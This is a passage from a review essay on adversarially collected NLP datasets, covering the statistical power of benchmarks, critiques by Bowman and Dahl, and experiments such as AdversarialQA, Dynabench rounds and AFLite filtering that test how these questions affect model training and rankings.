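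n ≈ 7.85 × d / (q − p)²

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), which Bowman and Dahl cite, estimated how often two systems agree by comparing the answers of ten strong models on GLUE. Its formula gives a d of about 12.5 percent for the first pair and 1.6 percent for the second.

| True accuracies | Separate questions, per system | Same questions for both |
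|---|---|---|
| 80% and 81% | 24,600 | 9,800 |
| 98% and 98.1% | 300,000 | 126,000 |
| Ratio | 12 | 13 |

So the second improvement needs 12 or 13 times as much data, not 100 times. Card and colleagues don't give the larger figure, which seems to come from the size of the gap alone. A gap ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many questions if d, the share of questions the systems disagree on, stays the same, but here it has to fall. A few thousand questions can detect the first improvement only if the systems disagree on as few as about 5 percent of them. Systems that are wrong on 2 percent and 1.9 percent of questions can't disagree on more than 3.9 percent, even if they never get the same question wrong. As errors become rarer, random variation shrinks, which offsets most of the effect of the smaller gap.

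The practical point still holds after the correction. SQuAD 2.0's test set has 8,862 questions, far fewer than 126,000. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 simple examples, each labelled by ten people, would cost over $1 million, so 126,000 would cost roughly a quarter of that. Only about 2,000 of those 126,000 would separate the two systems.

This is a good argument for hard questions, because a designer who could leave out the other 124,000 in advance would save a lot of money. But it doesn't show that the questions a model fails are the right ones to keep.

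### Four requirements for a benchmark

Bowman and Dahl set out four criteria that they think a benchmark of language understanding should meet:

1. The benchmark should be valid, which requires questions that cover the full range of skills involved.
2. The reference answers should be correct and unambiguous.
3. The questions should be numerous and hard enough to detect any difference that matters.
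4. The benchmark should expose harmful social biases in systems and shouldn't reward them.

Adversarial selection clearly helps with the third. It can also help with part of the first by removing questions that a crude shortcut can solve. But it can narrow the test's coverage. If the adversary answers questions about dates well and questions about pronouns badly, the test will end up with mostly pronoun questions and may miss a new system's trouble with dates.

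The method also makes the second criterion harder to meet. One of the paper's examples is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. Most American English speakers would say no, but some regulators have argued otherwise. A model that gives the minority answer is counted as having failed, so the question becomes a candidate for the dataset. The method addresses the fourth criterion only if the organisers send writers to look for bias.

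Bowman and Dahl conclude that collecting questions a model fails is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. It isn't necessary because designers can get statistical power from more questions, or from careful writers who produce harder ones, and it isn't sufficient because questions can be hard for reasons unrelated to the task. Both points are correct, but a method can be worth using without being necessary or sufficient. Their more damaging objection is that the method gives developers an incentive to build models that are "different without being better". A developer could train a new model on text that wasn't used to train the model that selected the questions, so that the new one makes different mistakes, and the benchmark wouldn't contain the questions that expose them.

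### An example with 100 questions

To illustrate this objection, suppose three models answer the same 100 questions. Model A, the adversary, gets 20 wrong. Model B also gets 20 wrong, but A missed only 5 of those. Model C gets 15 wrong, and A missed 12 of those. A designer then keeps only the 20 questions that A failed.

| Model | Score on all 100 questions | Errors among the 20 kept | Score on the 20 kept |
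|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20 | 0% |
| B | 80% | 5 | 75% |
| C | 85% | 12 | 40% |

C is the best of the three models, but B beats it by 35 points on the new test because the designer removed 15 of the 20 questions B got wrong and only 3 of the 15 C got wrong. B is no better than A, but it does well on the new test because it mostly fails different questions from A.

C looks like an improved version of A, since it corrects 8 of A's errors and introduces 3 new ones. B looks more like a rival model built on different data. C is the better model, but the test gives it a lower score because it resembles A, the adversary.

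The reversal depends on that resemblance. If the errors of B and C were unrelated to A's, we would expect B to miss about 4 of A's 20 questions and C about 3, for scores of about 80 and 85 percent, the same as on the full set. So the example shows that a filtered test can reverse a ranking, but not that it usually will. How often that happens depends on how much the errors of real models overlap, and researchers have measured how far rankings change in practice.

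The example also shows the problem with using one model's failures to reduce the number of questions. The questions that separate A from B are the 15 that only A gets wrong and the 15 that only B gets wrong. Selecting only the questions A fails removes the second 15, which are half of the useful evidence and all count against B.

### Why a score of zero may mean nothing

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that if a model ever makes a mistake, someone can collect its mistakes into a test on which it scores zero. A model that fails one question in a thousand gets the same zero as one that fails half the time. Models very similar to the one used to pick the questions will also score badly, whatever their ability.

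The same procedure can be applied to people. Suppose a careful reader answers 10,000 questions and disagrees with the official answer on 500, sometimes through a slip and sometimes because the question is open to interpretation. On a test made from those 500 questions, the reader scores zero. In the workshop slides *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman concludes that if a technique can make competent people appear to have no competence, its absolute scores give no information about ability.

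Bowman worries that researchers forget this when they cite the results. He found papers that took low scores on Adversarial NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs chosen to make particular models fail, as evidence that language models in general ignore negation or struggle with numbers. He calls this "underclaiming" and thinks it is as misleading as hype. It can leave people unprepared for what systems can do, and companies that see a system working will stop listening to researchers who say it can't work.

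Checking the questions more carefully only partly solves the problem. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) proposes a measure that counts a question as adversarial only if skilled people are more likely than models to answer it correctly, and that lowers the question's score when experts disagree. This would exclude the burrito question. But the careful reader slipped on questions that other people found clear, so a test made up of those questions would pass the check and still give that reader a zero.

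"Meaningless" is a little too strong for the scores of models that had no part in selecting the questions. If a new model that isn't closely related to the adversary correctly answers 95 percent of the questions the adversary got wrong, it can evidently do something the adversary couldn't. But neither that 95 percent nor a score of 40 percent measures the share of the task that a model has mastered.

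In his slides, Bowman calls the method promising for collecting training data, analysing how models behave, and comparing the robustness of a known set of models. For benchmarks, though, he recommends what he calls the "hard, slow, boring way", which is to work out which kinds of language and subject matter would be informative, hire careful people to collect a representative sample, and check it thoroughly. He argues that this is now affordable because pretrained models no longer need a large training set to go with every test. His first step is close to what Dunietz and colleagues ask for with their template of understanding.

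### What the defenders reply

Kiela and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. They accept that adversarial questions can be unnatural, and recommend combining them with ordinary ones so that a benchmark covers both the average and the worst case. That restores the lost coverage, but a combined score can still rank models wrongly. If a designer added the 20 selected questions to a fresh set of 100 ordinary ones with the same pattern of errors, B would get 95 of the 120 right and C only 93, so the worse model would still come first. Reporting the two scores separately avoids this, because designers can then use the score on ordinary questions to rank models by general ability.

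They also suggest using an ensemble, a group of models with different designs, so that the dataset doesn't depend too closely on one of them. How well this works depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a designer keeps every question that at least one of A, B and C gets wrong. This removes only the questions that all three got right, so each model loses the same number of correct answers and C stays five ahead. The rule treats the three models fairly and makes the test much shorter, but it doesn't guarantee fairness to a fourth model, which may have got some of the removed questions wrong.

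Recent benchmarks more often use a majority rule. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) studied panels that keep a question only if fewer than half of their members solve it. In a panel of eight, one member's vote changes the outcome only when exactly three of the other seven have solved the question. The question then stays unless that member also solves it, which brings the total to four. A model's own vote can therefore lower its score on the finished test but never raise it, as long as the same answers are used for voting and scoring.

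The penalty shrinks as the panel grows. Using stored results from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Li found that being on the panel lowered a model's score by an average of 4.07 points with eight models and 0.39 with 96. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the drop was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. This supports the defenders, since a model used as the only adversary loses its entire score. But the penalty is not negligible with eight models, and it can extend to related models outside the panel. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, other models in that family scored 0.66 points lower, relative to comparable models, than with a more varied panel. Neither benchmark tests reading comprehension in the SQuAD sense, and the panels were random, whereas real designers choose theirs.

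No panel can include models that don't exist yet. Kiela and colleagues call this "a very valid criticism". They hope current models are good enough for their shared failures to approximate what will be hard for future models, but admit they have no guarantee.

A changing benchmark also makes it difficult to compare new results with old ones. Kiela and colleagues reply that machine translation researchers already accept this, because their annual competition uses new test sets and nobody compares scores across years. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) offers a more practical answer. Developers upload the model itself instead of reporting a score, and the platform runs it, so the organisers can test old models on new questions. This solves the problem only for models whose owners are willing to upload them.

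Cost is a further objection. Each example in Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary datasets of the same kind. The price is likely to rise as models improve, because writers need more attempts for each success. Kiela and colleagues think adversarial benchmarks could still be good value if they last longer.

The number of attempts needed to make a model fail is also informative, and the two sides are closer on this than they seem. Dynabench's error rate of 34 percent counts every example that people tried, including those the model got right, so the rate isn't fixed in advance. The adversarial contests that Bowman and Dahl favour would also compare how hard it is to find valid failures in several systems. If the same writers need three attempts to fool one model and ten to fool another, they have shown that the second is harder to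 fool without using any model's failures to choose the questions that count. The comparison is fair only if the writers try equally hard against both models. Even then, it measures resistance to people who are trying to cause mistakes, which may differ from accuracy on the questions that users ask.

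## Experiments on training with questions that fooled a model

If a model fails questions because it lacks a skill, training on them should help it with other questions that need that skill. If the questions only exploit a quirk of that particular model, training on them should help with little besides similar trick questions. Several teams have tested this by training one copy of a model on adversarially collected questions and another on ordinary ones, then comparing the copies on questions neither has seen.

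### Three adversaries of increasing strength

To collect the AdversarialQA questions, Bartolo and colleagues had crowdworkers write questions about each SQuAD passage until a model's answer had an F1 of 40 percent or lower. They did this separately with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, which had been trained on SQuAD and had F1 scores of 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 on it. They collected 12,000 questions with each model, 10,000 of them for training. Workers fooled BiDAF on 59 percent of attempts, BERT on 47 percent and RoBERTa on 44 percent.

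For comparison, the team took 10,000 of SQuAD's own questions about the same passages. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 after training on each set of 10,000.

| Training questions | SQuAD | BiDAF's failures | BERT's failures | RoBERTa's failures | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| BiDAF's failures | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
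| BERT's failures | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| RoBERTa's failures | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

On the hardest set, RoBERTa scored 22.1 after training on SQuAD and 39.9 after training on questions that BiDAF failed. Although BiDAF is a much weaker model, training on its failures helped RoBERTa almost as much on this set as training on RoBERTa's own. The score on DROP, limited to questions whose answer is a span in the passage, also rose by 16 points. So what a model learns from these questions is useful elsewhere and doesn't just reflect the quirks of one system.

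RoBERTa's score on SQuAD falls from 82.8 to 72.1 as the adversary, the model the training questions were written to fool, gets stronger. Its score on Natural Questions, which pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia passages, rises at first and then also falls. Of the three adversarial training sets, the questions that BiDAF failed gave the best result on every test except the one made of questions that RoBERTa failed. This counts against the idea that training on harder questions always works better.

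Mixing in ordinary data removed the loss on SQuAD. When the team trained RoBERTa on all 87,599 SQuAD training questions plus 10,000 questions that had fooled it, it scored 86.5 on SQuAD, compared with 86.3 when trained on SQuAD alone. Its score on the hardest set still rose, from 26.7 to 45.9. Of the questions added to SQuAD, those that had fooled the strongest model helped most on the adversarial tests. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa overfits to these questions when trained on them alone, and that ordinary ones prevent this.

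After training on questions that had fooled it, BiDAF, by contrast, scored 11.6 on new questions of the same kind and 20.9 on SQuAD, compared with 15.7 and 54.3 after training on SQuAD. The benefit of training on hard questions therefore depends on the model as well as the questions.

### The same adversary, trained again

Training starts from partly random weights and shuffles the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each adversary ten times with new random seeds and tested the retrained models on the questions that the original had failed.

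The original models had an exact match of 0 on these questions by construction. On the development questions, the retrained copies averaged 10.7 percent for BiDAF, 19.7 for BERT and 15.7 for RoBERTa. A new copy of BERT, trained on the same data with the same design, could answer about a fifth of the questions that the original BERT had failed. Those questions were hard for one training run, so a designer who keeps them is selecting questions partly by chance.

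This also gives a baseline for the training results. A copy of RoBERTa trained again on SQuAD had an exact match of 16.1 on test questions that the original had failed. Adding 10,000 of the original's failures to the training data raised that to 34.7. Chance can therefore explain nearly half of the improvement over the original's score of zero on this test, but not the rest.

### A randomised comparison

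The comparison with SQuAD is imperfect because different crowdworkers wrote its questions, years earlier and under different instructions and pay. Some of the differences in the results may come from these factors rather than from the adversary.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned 741 people to one of three groups of question writers. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a newer language model), and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced some 50,000 questions per group.

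Writers in the adversarial groups could submit questions that the model got right. This let the team separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. Suppose that three of the five questions someone wrote about a passage fooled BERT. The team then built three datasets as follows:

- **Fooled:** the three questions that fooled BERT.
- **Random:** three questions picked at random from the same five.
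- **Standard:** three questions picked at random from the five that someone in the no-model group wrote about the passage.

The datasets therefore have the same passages and the same number of questions per passage. Each has about 11,300 training questions for the BERT comparison and 14,600 for the ELECTRA comparison. The team trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times each on every dataset.

Adversarial training data usually improved results on the AdversarialQA sets. On the hardest set, RoBERTa's exact match was 21.9 after training on the "fooled" questions and 12.8 after training on the standard ones. The other two models gained less, and in some cases nothing.

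The team also tested the models on twelve datasets from the competition described in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (2019), which measured whether reading systems can handle kinds of data they weren't trained on. BERT did worse on all twelve after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on standard ones, and RoBERTa and ELECTRA did worse on eleven. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, BERT's exact-match score was 23.5 after training on the questions that had fooled BERT and 35.1 after training on the standard ones.

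DROP was the exception. RoBERTa scored 34.1 on it when trained on the "fooled" questions and 24.4 when trained on the standard ones. DROP's makers had screened its questions against BiDAF, and people trying to fool BERT wrote more questions about numbers than the standard group did. The exception therefore fits the pattern of adversarial training data helping on adversarial tests.

### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

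The table below averages the exact-match scores that Kaushik and colleagues report for the twelve outside sets. The gap between "random" and "standard" shows the effect of having people try to fool a model. The gap between "fooled" and "random" shows the effect of then keeping only the questions that fooled it.

| Adversary | Model trained | Fooled | Random | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
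| BERT | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| BERT | ELECTRA | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |
| ELECTRA | BERT | 15.1 | 16.5 | 17.2 |
| ELECTRA | RoBERTa | 43.4 | 45.0 | 45.6 |
| ELECTRA | ELECTRA | 21.0 | 20.1 | 20.8 |

With BERT as the adversary, RoBERTa lost 1.3 points because the writers were trying to fool a model, and another 4.6 because the dataset kept only their successes. But on the three AdversarialQA sets, RoBERTa's average exact match rose from 24.3 after training on standard questions to 33.5 after training on a random sample of the writers' attempts. It was 32.8 after training on only the questions that fooled the model. All of the benefit therefore came from the writers' efforts, and discarding their unsuccessful questions reduced it by 0.7 points.

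Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the process of writing questions against a live model may matter more than success in fooling it. Their results support this for the gains on adversarial tests, but the losses on outside test sets come mostly from selecting the questions that fooled the model. Those losses are a problem for strict adversarial selection, which discards the questions the model got right, but much less so for a designer who shows writers a live model and keeps everything they write.

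There are two reasons for caution about the study's results. First, the "random" questions include many that fooled the model. Passages in the BERT comparison had on average at least two and a half such questions out of five, so about half or more of the random picks must have fooled BERT too. Second, including DROP raises the adversarial averages. Without it, RoBERTa's loss in the BERT comparison is 7.3 points for "fooled" and 2.6 for "random", so selection still accounts for most of the loss, but a smaller share than with DROP included.

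BERT averaged 33.2 when trained on the standard questions in the first comparison but only 17.2 in the second, although the same group of people had written both sets and the second was larger. ELECTRA's scores dropped similarly, so something other than the type of question must have affected those runs. RoBERTa's scores were steady, which makes its two rows the best evidence in the table. The 12-point loss on BioASQ probably exaggerates the effect, since RoBERTa lost about 6 points on the same test.

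Keeping only the questions that fooled the model could do harm by narrowing the range of questions and raising the share with wrong or unclear reference answers. Other workers checked only about 20 percent of the questions in this study. One published example of a question that fooled BERT is "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which is two questions.

### A second randomised study with the opposite result

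Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, also assigned writers at random and paid them a bonus for fooling the model, but did not require them to fool it. They collected 2,000 questions in each of 20 settings, including a standard one and an adversarial one, and had three people check every question. ELECTRA averaged an F1 of 58.8 on the MRQA sets when trained on the adversarial questions, compared with 52.0 when trained on the standard ones. Its score on SQuAD was slightly lower with adversarial training, at 85.0 against 85.7.

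The model that people tried to fool was far stronger than in the earlier study. It was a version of ELECTRA already trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA and a large set of machine-written questions, and only 1.86 percent of the adversarial questions fooled it. At that rate, about 37 of the 2,000 training questions fooled the model, which is too few to explain a gain of almost 7 points. The other 1,963 must have been better training material because people wrote them while trying to fool a model.

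The remaining adversarial settings support this. In them, a program suggested questions that the writers could use, edit or ignore, which raised the success rate to between 2.25 and 9.53 percent. The higher success rate did not produce a model that was better at reading comprehension in general. None of the 15 settings matched the score of 58.8 that writers achieved without help, though several did better on the hardest AdversarialQA questions.

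In both randomised studies, trying to fool the model mattered more than succeeding, but the results differ on whether trying helps with outside data. The strength of the model may explain the difference. In the earlier study, BERT had an F1 of only 49.1 even on the standard group's questions, so writers could collect their bonus with little thought and repeat whatever worked. Writers facing a model that almost never fails have a reason to keep trying new kinds of question. The later study's stricter checking, longer passages or smaller training sets could also have made the difference. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

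### Mixing adversarial and ordinary questions

Few developers would train only on adversarial questions, so the effect of adding them to ordinary data matters more. *Beat the AI* found that this mixture did not reduce performance on SQuAD, but the ordinary training data also came from SQuAD.

Kaushik and colleagues also used outside data to test models trained on mixtures of questions. RoBERTa trained on their original 23,100 examples, which came from Natural Questions, averaged 46.6 over the twelve outside sets. Adding about 11,300 standard questions raised the average to 47.7, and adding the same number of "random" questions raised it to 47.0. Adding the "fooled" questions lowered it to 42.2, but the score on the development questions for the original data hardly changed. Including ordinary questions in training seems to preserve a model's performance on similar questions, and a developer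 who tests only on those won't notice the drop on other data.

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) reports a more favourable result. Adding the 30,000 AdversarialQA training questions to SQuAD raised RoBERTa's average F1 on six of the MRQA sets from 60.9 to 64.2. About half of that gain came from improvement on one set, Natural Questions. The study did not test the effect of adding 30,000 new ordinary questions, which might have raised F1 as much.

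The same study also measured how often people could fool each finished model, assigning participants to models at random. They fooled the SQuAD-trained model on 20.7 percent of questions and the one also trained on AdversarialQA on 17.6 percent. This improvement was modest, even though the added training had doubled F1 on the hardest AdversarialQA questions, from 26.4 to 53.1. The researchers then used a program to write about 315,000 more questions in a mixture of the SQuAD and AdversarialQA styles. A model trained on these first reached an F1 of only 58.0 on the hardest AdversarialQA questions, but people fooled it on just 8.8 percent of their questions. So a model's score on a fixed set of old failures poorly predicted how often people could find new ones.

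### Twenty rounds instead of one

Defenders of Dynabench might object that a single round is not a fair trial, because the method is supposed to continue as the models improve. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) had reported that, after three rounds, training on the new data gave the best scores at the time on existing benchmarks for textual inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. That task is related to reading comprehension but isn't question answering.

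Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds of the same task. To make this affordable, they used only ten paragraphs, taken from old books on subjects such as yellow fever and Michael Faraday. One group of crowdworkers wrote statements without a model, another tried to fool a fixed version of RoBERTa, and a third tried to fool a version that the team retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round. The team kept every statement whose label other workers confirmed, whether or not it had fooled a model.

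For the test, three of the authors and five other researchers wrote 1,000 new statements about the same paragraphs without using a model. They removed 21 that too many people labelled differently. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements from the third group got 84.4 percent right. It made 26 percent fewer errors than the model trained on standard statements, which therefore got about 79 percent right. People averaged 93.2 percent.

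The standard statements produced the best model for the first four rounds. After that, adding more of them helped little, while the adversarial statements kept improving the model. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much, but Wallace and colleagues calculate that a small number of them was still better value for money. When they trained a different model, ALBERT, on the finished datasets, the order was the same but the gap was smaller. ALBERT scored 85.8 percent with statements written against the changing adversary, 84.6 with those written against the fixed one and 83.1 with those written against no model.

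The test set may favour the adversarial data somewhat. Its writers wanted the statements to be challenging, and researchers testing the hypothesis that many rounds would help wrote more than two thirds of them. The team found the same trend on a second set that pooled material from all three groups, but two of those groups were adversarial.

The larger limit is that training and testing used the same ten paragraphs. The team also tested the models on MNLI, a standard inference benchmark, and on HANS, a diagnostic set that checks whether models rely on word overlap as a shortcut. On both, models trained on data from the three collection methods scored similarly to each other and to the model they started from. Twenty rounds improved the model's performance on the ten paragraphs, but not measurably on other text. Wallace and colleagues hope that spreading the same effort over many more paragraphs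 would improve performance more generally, but they haven't shown this.

### How the results fit together

Of the three main studies, one reports good transfer, one reports harm and one reports a long-term advantage. These results may not conflict, because the studies tested their models on different things.

In all three studies, training on adversarial data helped on tests that resembled it. *Beat the AI* found gains on other adversarial questions, including DROP, and Kaushik and colleagues found a similar gain on the same adversarial questions. Wallace and colleagues found gains on hard statements about familiar paragraphs. None of the three found a general gain on unrelated data. In *Beat the AI*, training on questions that BERT or RoBERTa failed gave Natural Questions scores within about a point of those from training on SQuAD, and only the questions that BiDAF failed clearly improved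 RoBERTa's score.

The amount of data per passage also differed. Kaushik and colleagues ran one round and had about three questions per passage, while Wallace and colleagues finished with around 700 statements per paragraph. A few odd, difficult examples may be hard to learn from, but a large number may cover most of what a paragraph can be made to imply. Wallace and colleagues' early rounds, in which standard data did better, fit this explanation. But it can't fully explain the difference, because *Models in the Loop* found a clear benefit on outside data from only 2,000 questions.

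That result is the exception. It also had the strongest adversary and the fewest successes, so it gives little support for keeping only the questions a model fails.

### Whether the outside sets reward understanding

The case against adversarial training data depends mainly on the twelve MRQA test sets, and a defender of such data can question whether they measure comprehension. The competition's organisers assembled them to test whether systems could handle data that differed from their training data. Nobody had first specified what a reader should understand from these texts, and Dunietz and colleagues would want that specification before treating a higher score as better comprehension.

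Some of the twelve sets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions, also reward shortcuts. Bartolo and colleagues examined 100 questions from each of several datasets and found that the passage states the answer almost word for word for 57 percent of SQuAD's questions and 42 percent of those from Natural Questions, but only 8 percent of the questions that BiDAF failed. A model trained on ordinary questions will have learned to look for a sentence that resembles the question. If adversarial training weakens that habit, the model could score lower on SQuAD and Natural Questions even as its comprehension improves.

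If this were the main reason for the losses, they should be largest on the sets where matching words works best and disappear where it doesn't work. RoBERTa's scores with BERT as the adversary are mixed evidence for this. On RACE, which comes from school exams, RoBERTa scored slightly higher with the "random" questions than with the standard ones (31.6 against 29.5), and on DROP it gained a lot. Both sets often require more than finding a matching sentence.

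But the losses were also large on DuoRC, where questions and passages come from different accounts of the same film, so their wording often differs. RoBERTa scored 41.1 there when trained on standard questions, 36.7 on random ones and 31.4 on those that fooled BERT. On HotpotQA, whose designers wanted questions that take several steps, the scores were 52.0, 50.7 and 46.5. Shortcuts may therefore account for part of the loss, but a defender can't attribute all of it to them.

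The adversarial test sets have the opposite problem. Models trained on adversarial questions do well on them partly because the training and test sets overrepresent the same kinds of question. A fair comparison would need a test that favours neither collection method and covers content chosen for a reason. The expert-written statements of Wallace and colleagues come closest, but they cover only ten paragraphs and were written for a different task.

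### Whether the results hold for current models

BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA date from 2018 to 2020 and are obsolete. Each needed thousands of example questions before it could answer in SQuAD's format, so the choice of those examples had a large effect. Current language models can answer such questions without special training, and a developer would add adversarial questions to much larger and more varied data.

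A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no repetition of these experiments with current models. The closest study it found, *Exploring Weaknesses in Function Call Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), concerns function calling, in which a model chooses a software tool and fills in its inputs to meet a user's request. The researchers used a program to rewrite requests in ways that exposed a model's weaknesses, then added the results to ordinary training data. This raised overall accuracy more than adding requests that a language model had simply generated, and a second round brought further gains.

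The training method mattered a great deal, however. With Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, reinforcement learning gave the most consistent improvement, while ordinary retraining of the whole model sometimes made it worse. The original model was also still better than the retrained versions at recognising when none of the available tools was suitable. These gains on the targeted problem and losses elsewhere resemble the older results, but the task is too different to confirm them.

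*Beat the AI* gives a reason not to assume that either the gains or the losses will persist with newer models. BiDAF learned nothing from the questions it had failed, but BERT and RoBERTa, which were only two or three years newer, learned a good deal from them.

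## Experiments on whether adversarial test sets rank models fairly

Questions that make good training material can still make an unfair test. The earlier example with 100 questions showed that keeping only the questions one model fails can put a worse model ahead of a better one. Several teams have measured how often this happens with real models, usually by filtering an existing dataset with different models and comparing the resulting rankings. Most of them worked on tasks other than reading comprehension.

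### How AFLite filters a dataset

Many of these experiments use AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced it to build a large set of pronoun problems modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge. They had 53,000 problems from crowdworkers, each with two possible answers, and used RoBERTa as the adversary. The procedure has six steps:

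1. Train the adversary on a small part of the data (here 6,000 problems), then discard that part.
2. Run the adversary on every remaining problem and record its embedding, the list of numbers with which the model represents the problem.
3. Train 64 simple classifiers to predict the right answer from the embedding, each on a different random sample of 10,000 problems.
4. Give each problem a predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that didn't train on it.
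5. Remove the 500 problems with the highest scores, leaving in any that score below 75 percent.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on what is left until a round removes fewer than 500 problems, or fewer than 10,000 remain.

AFLite kept about a quarter of the problems. In one that it removed, a monkey loves playing with balls and ignores blocks because he "found them exciting". A system can link "exciting" to "loved" because both are positive words, without understanding the sentence. In one that it kept, Robert wakes up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" has less time to get ready for school. A system can't use the same shortcut here because neither name has a positive or negative word attached to it.

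AFLite removes questions whose right answers are easy to predict from their embeddings, but it can't tell whether the prediction relies on a shortcut or on comprehension of the question. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) concede in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* that the method may discard examples that are simply easy.

"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" applied AFLite to several existing datasets, including SNLI, in which a system decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows accuracy on SNLI before and after filtering with three adversaries. ESIM is an older model than the other two, and the human scores come from individual annotators' labels.

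| Adversary | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's lead over BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 92.6 | 1.3 | 88.1 |
| ESIM | 74.7 | 78.9 | 4.2 | 82.3 |
| BERT | 61.8 | 71.4 | 9.6 | 80.3 |
| RoBERTa | 57.0 | 62.6 | 5.6 | 77.8 |

Filtering lowered the models' scores much more than people's. It also widened RoBERTa's lead over BERT, as defenders of the method hope, since a wider gap takes fewer questions to detect. RoBERTa stayed ahead even on questions it had helped select, but its lead was 9.6 points when BERT was the adversary and only 5.6 when RoBERTa was, which suggests that serving as the adversary puts a model at some disadvantage.

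The comparison with people changes even more. RoBERTa scores 4.5 points above people on the full dataset, 3.4 below them after filtering with ESIM, and 15.2 below them after filtering with RoBERTa itself. Someone who saw only the last result might conclude that RoBERTa was far worse than people at this task.

Le Bras and colleagues filtered the training data as well as the test data, which left 92,000 of the 550,000 training examples in the RoBERTa version. The smaller training set explains little of the drop in RoBERTa's score, because the model still scored 88.3 after training on 92,000 random examples. They also filtered QNLI, a version of SQuAD in which models decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from above 90 percent to 77.7. But they compared only two or three main models on each of these datasets, too few to show much about rankings.

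### Eighteen adversaries and four datasets

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) directly tested how adversarial test sets rank models. One of the four authors, Samuel Bowman, is a leading critic of adversarially built benchmarks. The team used 18 language models, including several versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and the newer DeBERTa, and four datasets. MNLI and SNLI are inference tasks, and SocialIQA asks common-sense questions about social situations. Cosmos QA, the only reading-comprehension set, has multiple-choice questions that require common sense as well as the passage.

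The team adapted AFLite to filter only the test questions. The 64 classifiers trained on the training examples and voted on the test questions, and the team removed any question that at least 75 percent of them got right. Each of the 18 models served as the adversary in turn. The team then trained fresh copies of all 18 on the full training data and tested them on every filtered set. This gave 18 new rankings for each dataset to compare with the original one.

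The filtered tests were harder for nearly every model, and stronger adversaries generally made them harder. On the full MNLI test, 16 of the 18 models scored between 81 and 91 percent. After filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model, none scored above 45 percent, and guessing would score about 33 percent. A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the adversaries got stronger, perhaps because strong adversaries remove some of the questions on which crude shortcuts fail.

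The rankings also changed with the adversary. On MNLI and SNLI, filtering with strong models greatly distorted the original order. A model usually dropped several places when it was tested on data filtered with its own pretrained base (the version before any training on the task). The only models that didn't drop were the weakest, which were already at the bottom, and no model moved up.

Phang and colleagues offer a less damaging explanation for some of the disorder. If a filter removes almost everything that models can answer, they will mostly be guessing on the rest, and their order will be largely random. As a rough illustration, if 1,000 questions survive and every model gets about 40 percent right, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 2 points, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. Eighteen models spread evenly over 10 points would be only 0.6 points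 apart, so many neighbours would swap places by chance.

Guessing can't easily explain why a model falls in the ranking on a test filtered with its own base model. If guessing reshuffled the ranking at random, the best models would move down, since they can't move up, but models in the middle should move up about as often as down. None of the models in the middle moved up.

People also disagreed more about the answers to the surviving questions. In MNLI and SNLI, five people labelled each test example, and the makers kept it only if at least three agreed. Average agreement was 88.5 percent (about 4.4 people out of five) on the full MNLI test, but 73.2 percent (about 3.7) on the examples that survived the strongest adversary. Agreement was about 91 percent on examples that the filter removed in the first round, whichever model was the adversary.

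So a ranking on the filtered test depends heavily on the examples that people disagree about most. Phang and colleagues think these examples still have some value. They suggest collecting more human labels for them and asking models to predict how people's answers divide, because simple accuracy counts a reasonable minority answer as a mistake.

A one-page workshop version of the study by Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022), with the same title, adds a third method. Altering existing examples with a program called TextFooler also made tests harder. Its abstract still describes rankings as potentially unstable and advises researchers to "tread carefully" with all three methods.

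### How well the rankings held up in reading comprehension

The ranking of models changed less on Cosmos QA. Most models still scored far above chance after filtering with the strongest adversaries, and strong models tended to beat weak ones, although the exact order depended on the adversary.

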